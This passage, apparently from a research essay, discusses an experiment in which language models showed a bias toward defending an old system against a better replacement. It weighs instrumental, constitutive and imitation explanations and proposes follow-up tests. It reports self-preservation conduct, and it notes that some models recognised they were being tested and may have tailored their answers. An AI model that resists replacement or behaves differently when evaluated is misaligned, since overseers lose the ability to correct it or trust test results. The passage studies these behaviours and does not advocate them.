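The instrumental account does not easily explain these results if we assume the model's goal is to serve the organization. The replacement was always better on average, so a model with that goal should usually accept replacement, like the indifferent delivery robot. In another version of the test, the old system was more likely to write malicious or insecure code. All six models tested still showed the bias, which rose in three and fell in three. A model might have some goal that its replacement would not share, but the test gives no evidence of one.

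More reasoning also reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, another open model, the rate fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. If reasoning led models to conclude that survival serves their goals, we might expect it to increase the bias. However, some reasoning models detected that they were being tested, so they may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want.

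The constitutive account does not explain the results any better. The same model, with the same weights, defends the old system or argues for its removal depending on which part the prompt gives it, and neither decision affects the model itself. A fixed preference for its own continued existence could explain the first decision but not the second. The model is defending a role it was given a few sentences earlier. A defender of the account could say that the model infers from the prompt which system it is and then gathers evidence for being that system. That would fit the results, but it would have fitted equally well if the model, cast as the old system, had accepted replacement. Sun and Firestone made the same objection to self-prediction.

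Imitation seems to us the simplest explanation of the reversal. People who hold a job tend to stress the risks of replacing them, while applicants tend to stress the benefits of change, and human writing used to train models contains many examples of both. But Migliarini and colleagues did not vary the models' training data, so their experiment does not test this explanation. They caution that their measure captures the preferences models reveal in their choices, not the motives behind them.

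A low score is also hard to interpret. When the researchers used real test results and addressed each model by its own name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival in 51% to 100% of trials, including some rivals with lower test results. An agent that accepts a worse replacement also fails Mao's condition, because it values its own operation at less than what that operation contributes to the goal.

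Researchers could separate the instrumental account from imitation by training similar models on different stories about machines facing replacement, then varying whether staying in operation would help with the task. A change in the models' choices would favour imitation if it followed the stories, and the instrumental account if it followed the usefulness of staying in operation. It is harder to design a test that could favour the free-energy account, because that account would have to predict a model's choices from how surprising each outcome is under the model, and a language model learns this largely from the text it is trained to imitate.
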